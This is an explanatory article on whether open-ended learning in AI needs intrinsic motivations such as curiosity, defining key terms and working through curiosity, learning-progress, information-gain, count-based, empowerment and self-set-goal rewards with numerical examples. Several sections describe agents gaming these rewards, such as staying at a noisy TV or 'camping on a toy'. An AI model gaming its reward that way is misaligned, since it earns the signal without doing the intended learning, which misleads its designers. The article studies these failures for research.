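# Does Open-Ended Learning Require Intrinsic Motivations Such as Curiosity?

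## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps producing new skills or knowledge with no fixed final task. People are the usual model. A child learns to crawl, then to ask questions, and may later take up engineering or the cello, without ever being given a complete list of what to learn. Since about 1990, researchers in machine learning and robotics have tried to build systems that learn this way. Many of them think such a system needs drives of its own, such as curiosity, a taste for novelty, or an urge to control its surroundings. Psychologists call these drives intrinsic motivations. Other researchers think ordinary rewards or a good supply of opponents and problems would be enough.

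Whether open-ended learning requires intrinsic motivation depends heavily on what "open-ended", "intrinsic" and "requires" mean, and the literature is loose about all three.

### Learning from reward

Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The state changes, and a reward function gives the result a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Learning means adjusting the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximizes the expected value of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

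If a robot arm earns a point only when three wooden blocks stand in a tower, an untrained arm that moves at random will almost never earn one, so it will have almost nothing to learn from. Any agent that learns from rewards has to divide its time between exploitation, which means doing what has earned reward so far, and exploration, which means trying things to find out what might earn more.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and does not specify where it comes from, a point Barto (2012) emphasized in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. The same learning algorithm works whether a machine is rewarded for building a tower or for being surprised, so one can give a machine something like curiosity by writing a suitable reward function.

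### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

The idea of intrinsic motivation began as an objection to the psychologist Clark Hull's 1940s theory that all animal behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and that relieving a need acts as the reward. On that theory, an animal explores because exploring has led to food before. The editorial *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (2014) credits Harry Harlow and colleagues with first using the term, in 1950, for whatever kept rhesus monkeys working at mechanical puzzles without being offered food.

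Robert White argued in 1959 that psychologists could not simply add exploration and manipulation drives to Hull's list, because neither drive meets a bodily need or ends in a climax the way eating does. He grouped them as one urge towards competence, meaning effective dealings with the environment. Daniel Berlyne instead studied what attracts attention. He named novelty, surprise and complexity, and thought that moderate amounts attract the most. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later gave the definitions that most authors now repeat: people are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate outcome such as a prize.

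Computer scientists took up both strands. Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into a reward for better prediction in 1991, and Barto, who cites White as a major influence, worked from 2004 on agents that build up reusable skills. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods that followed into the same two groups. Knowledge-based drives reward an agent for experience that departs from what it expects or improves its model of the world, while competence-based drives reward it for reaching goals it has set itself. An agent that sets its own goals and practises reaching them is called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

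Barto concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, with no clean line between them. Eating is near the extrinsic end because it bears directly on reproductive success, while play is near the intrinsic end because its benefits are delayed and uncertain. He also showed that the two kinds of reward can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the learner. An animal's brain produces every reward signal, whether the trigger is food or a puzzle, and curiosity usually needs an outside object.

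Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, offers a test that is easier to apply to machines, based on what the mechanism measures. An extrinsic motivation tracks material resources in an animal, such as blood sugar, and progress on the user's goals in a robot. A typical intrinsic motivation tracks what the learner knows or can do. The two also behave differently over time. Hunger returns after it is satisfied, whereas interest in a particular novelty returns only if the learner forgets what it absorbed. Baldassarre lists some exceptions to the test. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over what it will later observe, doesn't measure knowledge, yet he counts it as intrinsic because it too leads to new skills.

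For machines, we can define an extrinsic reward as a score given from outside the learner for doing an assigned task. An intrinsic motivation is a signal computed from the learner's own experience that steers its behavior regardless of any task.

Nearly every learning algorithm learns from surprise by comparing a prediction with an outcome and correcting itself. Barto insisted on separating this from surprise as a motive. A robot that revises its forecast when a round block rolls off the table is only learning from surprise. If it then pushes more round blocks because its forecasts about them are still improving, it also has a drive.

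A learner may also seek knowledge for different reasons. Instrumental curiosity is seeking information because it helps to reach some other goal, and final curiosity is seeking information for its own sake. If the robot is one block short and lifts the lid of a box to see whether the block is inside, its curiosity is instrumental, and it stops looking once the tower is built. A robot with final curiosity would look inside the box even if it didn't need a block.

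The usefulness of information doesn't settle whether the drive to seek it is final or instrumental, because a drive can be final for the learner even if evolution or a designer built it in as a means to something else. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes a baby that moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to see what happens. Learning to predict the effects will later help the baby plan how to escape hunger and heat, but the mechanism he proposes rewards the better prediction itself, whether or not hunger ever comes up. Barto similarly explains that evolution made exploring rewarding because it helped animals survive, and that an animal doesn't need to know this reason.

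### What counts as open-ended

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found over 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the term and very few that defined it. They start with a process that generates tokens over time, where a token can be anything, such as an observation, a behaviour or a goal. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time $t$, there is a later time $t'$ at which it generates a token that is new from that observer's perspective. The number of distinct tokens therefore has no upper bound.

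They then apply this to agents with goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what has happened, and in the goal-conditioned version it also depends on which goal the agent is pursuing. Such a problem is open-ended if the goals come from an open-ended process. They concede that this definition includes trivial cases, such as an agent told to count to ever larger numbers, at least if the observer sets a low standard for open-endedness.

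Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, set a tighter condition. Their observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and keeps trying to predict what comes later. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $X_T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The sequence is novel if

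$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and some artifact further off will always be harder to predict than the one now in view. The sequence is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that seeing more of the history always helps in predicting a given artifact. A system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

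A television showing random static does not meet the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and after that it gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to a new arbitrary kind of static, the output is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them.

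Hughes and colleagues count several existing systems as open-ended by this standard, including AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go largely by playing itself, and AdA, an agent that trained on tasks drawn from some 25 billion variants in a simulated world. The artifacts in these cases are successive versions of the agent, which ties the definition to learning. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only up to that point. The same qualification applies to any experiment, since none runs forever. An experiment can show that one learner keeps producing novelty for longer than another.

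Neither definition mentions motivation. Sigaud and colleagues allow goals to come from the environment, from the agent itself, or from the agent's own goal generator under the influence of other people. They add that setting its own goals doesn't guarantee that an agent is open-ended, because it may keep choosing from the same short list.

### The claim and its rivals

Defenders of the necessity claim differ widely in how strongly they state it. Schmidhuber (2010) gives one of the strongest versions in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, writing that to build an agent that never stops generating novel and surprising data, "we need two learning modules": a predictor that learns from the agent's growing history, and a reinforcement learner whose reward is the predictor's progress. He illustrates this with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn,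 and each blue box holds noise. An agent with this reward learns to open red boxes, including ones it has never seen.

Colas, Karch and colleagues report the developmental school's view that open-ended repertoires of skills "can only be achieved by autotelic agents". According to Sigaud and colleagues' summary, Baldassarre argued in 2011 on biological grounds that only intrinsic motivations could produce open-ended learning machines, because they track the gain of information in the brain, while extrinsic motivations track the state of the body.

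Other papers word the claim much more softly. Kaplan and Oudeyer (2007), in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, say only that intrinsic motivation "might be a crucial step". Santucci, Oudeyer, Barto and Baldassarre (2020), in the editorial *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, describe the research aim of building agents that generate their own motivational signals and so acquire skills likely to be useful later. They mention evolutionary computation and information theory as other approaches to autonomous agents.

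The argument for intrinsic motivation is that nobody can write a reward in advance for a skill that nobody has anticipated, and a learner gains little more from a reward for a known task once it has mastered the task. Passive learning from data does not solve this problem. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) explains that it "just analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it". The learner therefore needs a way to choose what to learn next, and it can use learning progress, which a system can compute at any moment, on any subject, without a designer's help.

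The argument is persuasive up to its last step. It gives good reason to think that something must steer a learner toward useful new experience, but it doesn't show that this something must be a reward for learning, still less that the learner itself must have learning as a goal.

There are two objections to the last step. The first is that maximizing ordinary reward is enough, because an agent that wants reward in a rich world will have to find things out, so instrumental curiosity is sufficient. The second is that substitutes are enough, because opponents, generated problems, changing environments or plain prediction can supply new things to learn without any drive in the learner. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes as unresolved the closely related question of whether general intelligence needs intrinsic motivation or whether such motivation is one means of exploration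 among many.

### What "requires" can mean

Some authors come close to making it true by definition that open-ended learning requires intrinsic motivation. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) define a skill as a goal plus a policy for reaching it, and infer that open-ended skill discovery "presupposes" the ability to invent one's own goals. This follows only if nobody else may supply the goals. Sigaud and colleagues object more generally that earlier definitions tied open-ended learning to a bundle of properties, including intrinsic motivation, and so hid what is specific to it. There is little point in arguing over a claim that is true by definition, because no experiment could count against it.

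At the other extreme, the claim might be that no possible learner could do without such a drive. A single counterexample would refute this. Biological evolution may already be one, since it keeps producing new forms without anything resembling curiosity, though only a loose definition of "learner" would include it. A cleaner test is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that can work out in advance what every experiment will eventually be worth. Whether that agent would explore enough on ordinary reward alone is a mathematical question.

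The claim is most interesting when applied to real learners, which have limited time and computation. The robot cannot calculate what each poke at a block will be worth years from now. An easily computed signal such as surprise might stand in for that calculation, and perhaps nothing else within the robot's limits could. Barto's account of evolution fits this version of the claim well. He calls built-in rewards for acquiring knowledge and skill a parsimonious way of getting animals to acquire them.

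The weakest reading is that drives are merely useful. Schmidhuber reports that intrinsic rewards could substantially speed up the learning of goal-directed tasks in his systems from 1991 to 2002. This is evidence only that the drives are useful. To show that they are needed, one would have to show that comparable learners without the drive stall even when they have opponents or generated problems to work on.

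### Where a drive can sit

The robot with the blocks can have a drive in any of five places. The most common is the reward used for training. The owner still gives a point for a tower, and the training program adds a bonus whenever the robot's predictions about the blocks improve. Schmidhuber writes the total reward as a combination of an external and an intrinsic part, such as their sum. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) points out that this changes only what goes into the number the agent maximizes, and that the agent still maximizes a single number.

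A drive can also be built into the rule that selects data or tasks. Here the robot earns ordinary points while a scheduling program chooses its exercises, starting with two blocks, then three, then a cylinder once success with three stops rising. The program chooses according to learning progress, but the robot earns no points for that progress. The labels are hard to apply here. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent extrinsic if its goals come from outside, even when the outside source picks them to speed up the agent's learning. If the same scheduler is moved into the robot's own software, the robot becomes autotelic. Colas, Karch and colleagues note in their 2020 survey that designers can often convert externally motivated methods this way.

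The environment can keep supplying new problems even when no part of the system measures learning, novelty or progress. For example, if a second arm at the table gets a point for every tower it topples, each improvement in one arm creates a new problem for the other.

If a language model controls the arm, the drive may be a written instruction to think of a task when nobody has given it one. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) used such an instruction with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) deliberately gives its agent, Eko, no prompt to generate tasks, experiment or play, and examines whether it does so anyway. Robots with built-in drives also depend on their designers. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), most developmental approaches assume that someone hard-codes the robot's high-level purposes or supplies them in structured form.

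Finally, curiosity can be among the trained agent's own goals. A robot with this goal leaves a half-built tower to examine an unfamiliar block even after training ends, when the bonus and the scheduler are gone, the prompt doesn't mention exploring, and the robot loses points by doing so. A curiosity bonus during training does not guarantee this result. The bonus may only have made the robot try enough things to become good at building towers, after which it does nothing else. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that a training signal has merely pushed to explore from agents with an interest in the task itself. The training code will not show which kind of robot training has produced, so someone has to observe what the robot does when exploring earns it nothing.

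## How curiosity, empowerment and self-set goals are computed

When the training program adds a drive to the task reward as a bonus, the agent's total reward is:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward at step $t$, $r^{i}_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. The drives differ in how they compute $r^{i}_t$. Each also has its own way of failing, because an agent may find ways to increase $r^{i}_t$ without learning anything.

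### Prediction error

The oldest of these drives pays the agent for surprise. The agent has a world model $f$, which takes the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next state. The reward is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

$$r^{i}_t = \lVert f(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Schmidhuber proposed this in work from 1990 and 1991. The model updates after each step, so repeating an action earns less reward, and the agent moves on to things the model still gets wrong. He called this loss of interest boredom.

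Measuring the distance between predicted and actual camera images pixel by pixel, the obvious method, works badly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent looking at leaves in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the error stays high and the agent keeps looking, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

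Their solution is to measure the error in learned features. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, $\phi(s)$. A second network, the inverse model, predicts which action the agent took from the features before and after a step. Training the two together preserves whatever helps to identify the action, such as the position of the agent's arm, but does not push the features to encode the leaves. A third network predicts the next features, and the reward is its squared error, $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is a scaling factor.

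This deals with randomness the agent cannot influence, but not with randomness it can set off. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Since the agent's action changes the picture, features that track the effects of actions can track the picture too. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm, too small a model or an incomplete view of the scene also leaves prediction errors that never go away, even if the world is not truly random.

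### The noisy TV in numbers

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Suppose a robot can look at either of two panels. The first is a screen on which every pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random each time the robot looks. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever colour comes up, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many times the robot looks. The second panel shows a fixed pattern that the robot doesn't know yet. The robot's error on this panel also starts at 0.25, but it falls by a fifth with each look.

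| Visit | Error, screen | Error, pattern | Progress, screen | Progress, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.007 |

If the reward is the error, the robot gets 0.25 from its first visit to the pattern and would get only 0.20 from a second. A look at the screen still yields 0.25, so the robot goes there and stays. Endless visits to the pattern would yield only 1.25 in total, which the robot would get from five looks at the screen.

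If the reward is progress, meaning the fall in error that a visit brings about, the robot gets 0.05, 0.04 and 0.032 from its first three visits to the pattern and nothing from the screen, so it studies the pattern. The rewards from the pattern add up to 0.25, the initial error. By the tenth visit they are close to zero, and the robot is ready to look for something else to learn.

### Learning progress

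Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, replaced error with progress as the reward. He added a confidence network that learns to predict the world model's error in a given situation. After each action, both networks adjust to the observed result, and the reward is the resulting drop in expected error. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then looks for actions that maximize the sum of these drops over time. In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others learnable, the world model's error on the learnable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

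Schmidhuber had another reason besides noise. An agent that seeks prediction error is also drawn to the hardest material, but he wanted a system that would start with what was easy to learn.

Measuring progress is harder than the table suggests. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the 1991 idea in a simple one-step form:

$$r^{i}_t = e_{\text{before}}(s_t,a_t) - e_{\text{after}}(s_t,a_t)$$

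Both terms are errors on the same observation, one before the model has learned from it and one after. This takes little compute, but it can reward the robot for watching the random screen. Suppose a pixel comes up white. A model that learns fast enough to cut its error on the pattern by a fifth will move its guess for that pixel from 0.5 to about 0.553, and its error on the white pixel will fall from 0.25 to 0.20. The robot gets a reward of 0.05 for memorizing a random event, as much as it got from its first look at the pattern, and it will predict the next frame no better than before. Bhaskara and Wang expect such rewards to fade with training. The rewards do fade if the model makes smaller and smaller corrections, but not if the size of its corrections stays fixed.

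The remedy is to test the model on new observations and average its error over many of them. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's error on a new observation. The two errors are equal on average for the random screen, so the reward there averages zero.

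Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain when the model has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus this floor. Once the critic is accurate, the reward is 0.25 minus 0.25, or 0, for the screen and 0.25 minus 0, or 0.25, for the pattern. Earlier rewards are special cases. Setting the floor to zero gives plain prediction error, and setting it to the error just after the update gives the one-step rule. Because the reward depends on how much remains to be learned and ignores the speed of learning, the robot could spend a long time on a subject it learns very slowly.

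In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. These two methods each measure it with one extra network, although Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes in detail a robotics system that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built in 2007. The system divides the space of situations and movements into regions and keeps a separate record of errors for each, so a robot facing a blank wall compares its errors only with earlier errors at the wall. If it kept a single record for all regions, a robot that turned from the random screen to the wall would see its error drop from 0.25 to zero and would count the drop as learning.

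The system starts with a coarse division into regions and refines it as data come in, separating regions where learning proceeds at different rates. It usually chooses a movement from a region where errors have recently been falling fast. It occasionally picks another movement, because it can't discover progress in a region it never tries. The result resembles a curriculum. Oudeyer and colleagues compare the system to an infant who gains little from watching walls, because they are too easy to predict, or from guessing the colour of the next passing car, because it can't be learned. The infant instead spends time finding out how arm movements change what the hand does.

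Learning progress also has weaknesses as a reward. A subject that takes long practice before any improvement shows will give no reward until then, so the agent may drop it just before a breakthrough. Forgetting can also restore the reward. If the robot's model loses the pattern while the robot studies something else, the pattern will earn a reward of 0.05 again, and the robot could go back and forth between two things without ever fully learning either. The underlying problem, according to Bhaskara and Wang, is that the early formulas use only the latest observation, so they don't account for damage to what the model had already learned.

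### Compression progress

In his 2010 overview, Schmidhuber generalized progress from prediction to compression. Let $L(p,h)$ be the number of bits needed to store the learner's whole history $h$ with the help of a model $p$, counting both the model itself and a list of the places where it errs. The reward is the number of bits that an improved model saves on the same history:

$$r^{i} = L(p_{\text{old}},h) - L(p_{\text{new}},h)$$

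Suppose the history is a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Stored as they are, they take 1,000 bits. If a program that prints them takes 50 bits, the learner gets a one-time reward of 950 bits for finding it. A thousand random 0s and 1s take about 1,000 bits however long the learner studies them. Memorizing them doesn't help, because the model grows by as much as the list of errors shrinks.

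The definition also allows an agent to earn reward without acting, by finding a pattern in data that it collected long ago. But testing a model on the whole history takes more computation as the history grows, and the reward may arrive long after the action that made it possible. The best possible compression is not computable even in principle. Schmidhuber says his own implementations therefore used only parts of the history.

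### Information gain

Information gain rewards a change in what the agent believes. The agent assigns a probability $p(\theta)$ to each hypothesis $\theta$ about how the world works, and revises these probabilities after an observation $o$. The reward measures how far they have moved:

$$r^{i} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta\mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta\mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

To choose an action, the agent averages the information gain over the observations that might follow. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a lever lights a lamp and that it does nothing. The first pull shows which is true and gives a reward of 1 bit, so a second pull gives none. Once the robot knows that the screen is random, watching it gives no reward either, because no frame favours one hypothesis over another. Schmidhuber describes a system from 1995 that used this kind of reward, and the idealized knowledge-seeking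 agents of mathematical theory also maximize information gain.

When an agent is rewarded for gaining information, its behavior depends greatly on which beliefs count. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world instead of the laws behind it. Such an agent can keep earning reward by throwing a fair die forever, because it gains $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits each time it sees which face comes up.

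Information gain also depends on the range of hypotheses the learner can consider. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of $\pi$. A short program computes all of them, but a learner that only collects statistics on which digit follows which will find no pattern and treat the digits as noise.

Nobody can keep exact probabilities for every possible setting of a large neural network. A common substitute is to train several models from different starting points and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. On the random screen, their predictions all settle near 0.5, so the disagreement disappears. However, training several models takes more computation than training one.

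### Visit counts and random network distillation

Counting visits requires no world model. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, the bonus is $1/n(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. On the fourth visit the bonus is 0.25 or 0.5, and on the hundredth it is 0.01 or 0.1. Baldassarre notes that counting imitates a measure of knowledge, since the bonus falls with each visit whether or not the agent has learned anything about the state.

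The method suits a grid with a few hundred cells. It fails with images because even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible frames, about $10^{30}$, and a robot will practically never see the same one twice. Every frame of the random screen therefore counts as new. To address this, researchers use pseudo-counts, which treat earlier visits to similar states as partial visits to the current one. Novelty search, an evolutionary method, instead measures how far a behaviour is from the most similar earlier ones.

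Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to get something like a count from prediction error. They take a neural network $g$, set its weights at random and never train it. It turns any observation $x$ into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network $\hat g$ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus:

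$$r^{i} = \lVert \hat g(x) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

The numbers are arbitrary, but the second network's error in reproducing them is useful because it is small for observations like those the network has trained on and large for others. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits, training the network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the network had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

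"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that can't represent the answer or lacks the necessary information, and a failure of the training process. Only the first is a sign of novelty. The random network always gives the same output for the same input, and the network trained to predict that output can have the same structure, which removes the second and third causes. A coin toss soon stops earning a bonus because the predicting network learns the random network's outputs for heads and for tails. The random screen is harder because it keeps producing frames that the predicting network has never seen, so the bonus fades only to the extent that learning about some frames carries over to the rest.

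Two equally familiar states can also receive different bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct this inconsistency by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the rewards converge.

Bonuses shrink during training, so programs often divide them by their recent spread to keep their size steady. Belikov warns that if a program rescales novelty within each batch of experience, tiny differences between nearly identical episodes can count as much as larger differences did earlier, and the agent keeps earning novelty rewards when almost nothing is new.

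### Empowerment

The drives so far reward the agent for what it finds out. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, rewards it for being somewhere its actions make a difference. The definition comes from communication theory. Think of the world as a telephone line, with the agent's actions at one end and its later observations at the other. The agent's empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of that line, the largest number of bits that it could send to its own sensors by acting:

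$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that can be learned about the actions from the state after $n$ steps, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing those actions. If nothing happens by chance and the robot can see exactly where it is, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it could reach in $n$ steps.

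Suppose a robot on a large grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north. From an open cell, the robot can reach 13 cells, which are its own, the 4 next to it and 8 that are two steps away. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, where a move into a wall leaves the robot in place, it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. If the robot is switched off, it can only stay in its current cell, so its empowerment is 0 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment will leave the corner for open floor.

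If the floor is so slippery that every move ends in a random cell, the robot sees many places but has no empowerment, because the cell it lands in gives no information about which move it made. A button that scrambles the random screen provides at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the screen can show only whether the robot pressed the button.

Empowerment typically fails when the agent stays with something that is easy to control. A television on which a robot can select any of 100 channels offers 6.64 bits of empowerment, more than the open floor. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". He thinks every information-based reward has some version of the problem and that changing the agent probably won't solve it. He would instead change the world so that the agent has a limited store of energy. As the energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable and its empowerment falls, so it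 has to leave the toy and recharge.

Empowerment also doesn't decline with familiarity. The open cell has an empowerment of 3.70 bits on the thousandth visit, just as on the first, so the formula gives the robot no reason to learn something else. Empowerment is therefore an odd candidate for a drive towards open-ended learning, unless new skills would give the agent more control.

Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks. In one of Belikov's examples, the agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and then observes only whether they differed. If it makes both choices at random, neither one alone carries any information about the result, so looking one step ahead gives an empowerment of zero each time. The two choices together determine the result, so looking two steps ahead gives an empowerment of 1 bit. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps, since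 ten steps on the grid allow almost 9.8 million sequences.

Practical systems therefore estimate empowerment with an inverse model like the one Pathak and colleagues used. The agent gets more reward when it acts in varied ways and the model can still predict each action from its outcome.

### Skill discovery

A related method, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 as *Diversity Is All You Need*, applies this idea to whole patterns of behaviour. At the start of each episode the program draws a code $z$, say a number from 1 to 8, and the agent's policy receives it as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator $q$, sees the states that the agent visits and guesses the code. The reward is high when the guess is good:

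$$r^{i} = \log_2 q(z\mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

At first the agent ignores the code and the discriminator does no better than chance, so the reward is $\log_2\tfrac18 - \log_2\tfrac18 = 0$. If code 3 happens to coincide with a slight drift to the left, the discriminator learns to detect the drift, and training strengthens it. When every code leads to its own recognizable behaviour, the reward reaches 3 bits. A further term keeps the actions varied, so each skill is as random as it can be while remaining recognizable.

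The reward also cannot exceed three bits. Once the discriminator can tell the eight skills apart, the agent has no reason to make them more useful or ambitious. Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and divides it into wedges. It can collect the full reward by taking just one short step into each wedge. Adding more codes only makes the wedges thinner. The method also provides no way to combine skills, and it discourages two skills from passing through the same state, even when there are two good ways of doing the same job.

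### Agents that choose their own goals

An autotelic agent works with explicit goals. In the survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues, a goal consists of a compact description that the policy can take as input, such as "red block on blue block", and a function that checks whether the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores itself with the function, and trains on the result. The reward for reaching a goal is an ordinary reward, so the intrinsic motivation lies mostly in how the agent picks its goals.

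Competence progress is a common rule for choosing goals. The agent records its success rate on each goal and prefers goals where the rate has been rising. Suppose it stacks two blocks 95% of the time, the same as last week. Its success rate with three blocks has risen from 30% to 45%, and it has never stacked ten. The rule selects three blocks, because only that rate has risen. Some versions also respond to falling success, so that the agent returns to skills it is losing.

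Oudeyer and colleagues treat this as the learning progress principle applied to skill instead of prediction. They add that the learner doesn't have to be the one measuring progress, since a parent, a teacher or a well-designed game can do so.

The rule is reliable only after many attempts. If the true success rate is 50%, two batches of ten attempts will typically differ by about 20 percentage points by chance, so the improvement from 30% to 45% could easily be due to chance too. With thousands of possible goals, the agent can't try each one often enough and has to assume that it will make similar progress on similar goals. It makes no progress on goals it can't reach at all, just as it makes none on goals it has already mastered, so a hard goal may become attractive only after a lucky first success.

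Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, from 2011, drops the fixed set of goals. The system consists of a problem solver and a list of the tasks it can already do. It searches through pairs of a new task and a change to the solver, starting with pairs that are short to describe and quick to test. It accepts the first pair where the old solver fails at the new task and the changed solver can do both the new task and everything on the list. The new task then joins the list and the search starts again. The system therefore always adds the simplest problem that it can't yet solve but can learn to solve. Doing an old task faster may also count as a new task.

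PowerPlay avoids forgetting by design, but it must check that each change leaves the old skills intact. The simplest unsolved problem may also be dull. For example, a system that can add two-digit numbers may go on to three digits and then four, meeting both conditions every time. Whether this counts as open-ended depends on the observer, as it did with the agent that counts to ever larger numbers.

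### What the designer has to supply

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four ingredients in the classic accounts of computational curiosity: a predictive model that can learn, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for improving the model, and actions chosen to gain that reward. Learning progress has all four. Plain prediction error lacks the reward for improvement, and empowerment needs no learning if someone gives the robot a correct map.

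All of these drives also depend on choices that the agent did not make. Prediction error and learning progress need a model and a distance measure, and the measure affects what seems interesting. In an image of 10,000 black or white pixels, a block covering 50 of them can add at most 0.005 to the average squared error, even if the task depends on that block. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one square can add as much as 1, because every pixel changes color. Learned features reduce this problem, but the designer still chooses what they should preserve. Counting requires a decision about which states are the same, and information gain requires a set of hypotheses.

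Empowerment depends on which actions and sensors the robot has and how many steps it looks ahead. If the sensor detected only whether the robot was in a corner, the open cell's empowerment would no longer be 3.70 bits. Skill discovery needs the number of codes to be set, and an autotelic agent needs a space of possible goals and a way to check success. PowerPlay goes furthest towards inventing its own tasks, but it can only invent tasks that its programming language can express and its search can find in the available time.

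The environment must also contain something to learn. A robot rewarded for progress, with only the two panels to look at, can collect 0.25 from the pattern, and after that it has no reason to prefer either panel. Belikov concludes that an agent can exhaust or exploit any fixed intrinsic objective. He thinks open-endedness also requires a space of challenges that keeps growing, which might come from competing agents, generated environments or objectives that change as old behaviours become common.

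## Mathematical results on whether maximizing reward already produces exploration

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including learning. A squirrel that seeks only food still has to find out where nuts grow and remember where it buried them. On this view, exploration needs no separate reward, because an agent that knows too little about its environment already gets less reward.

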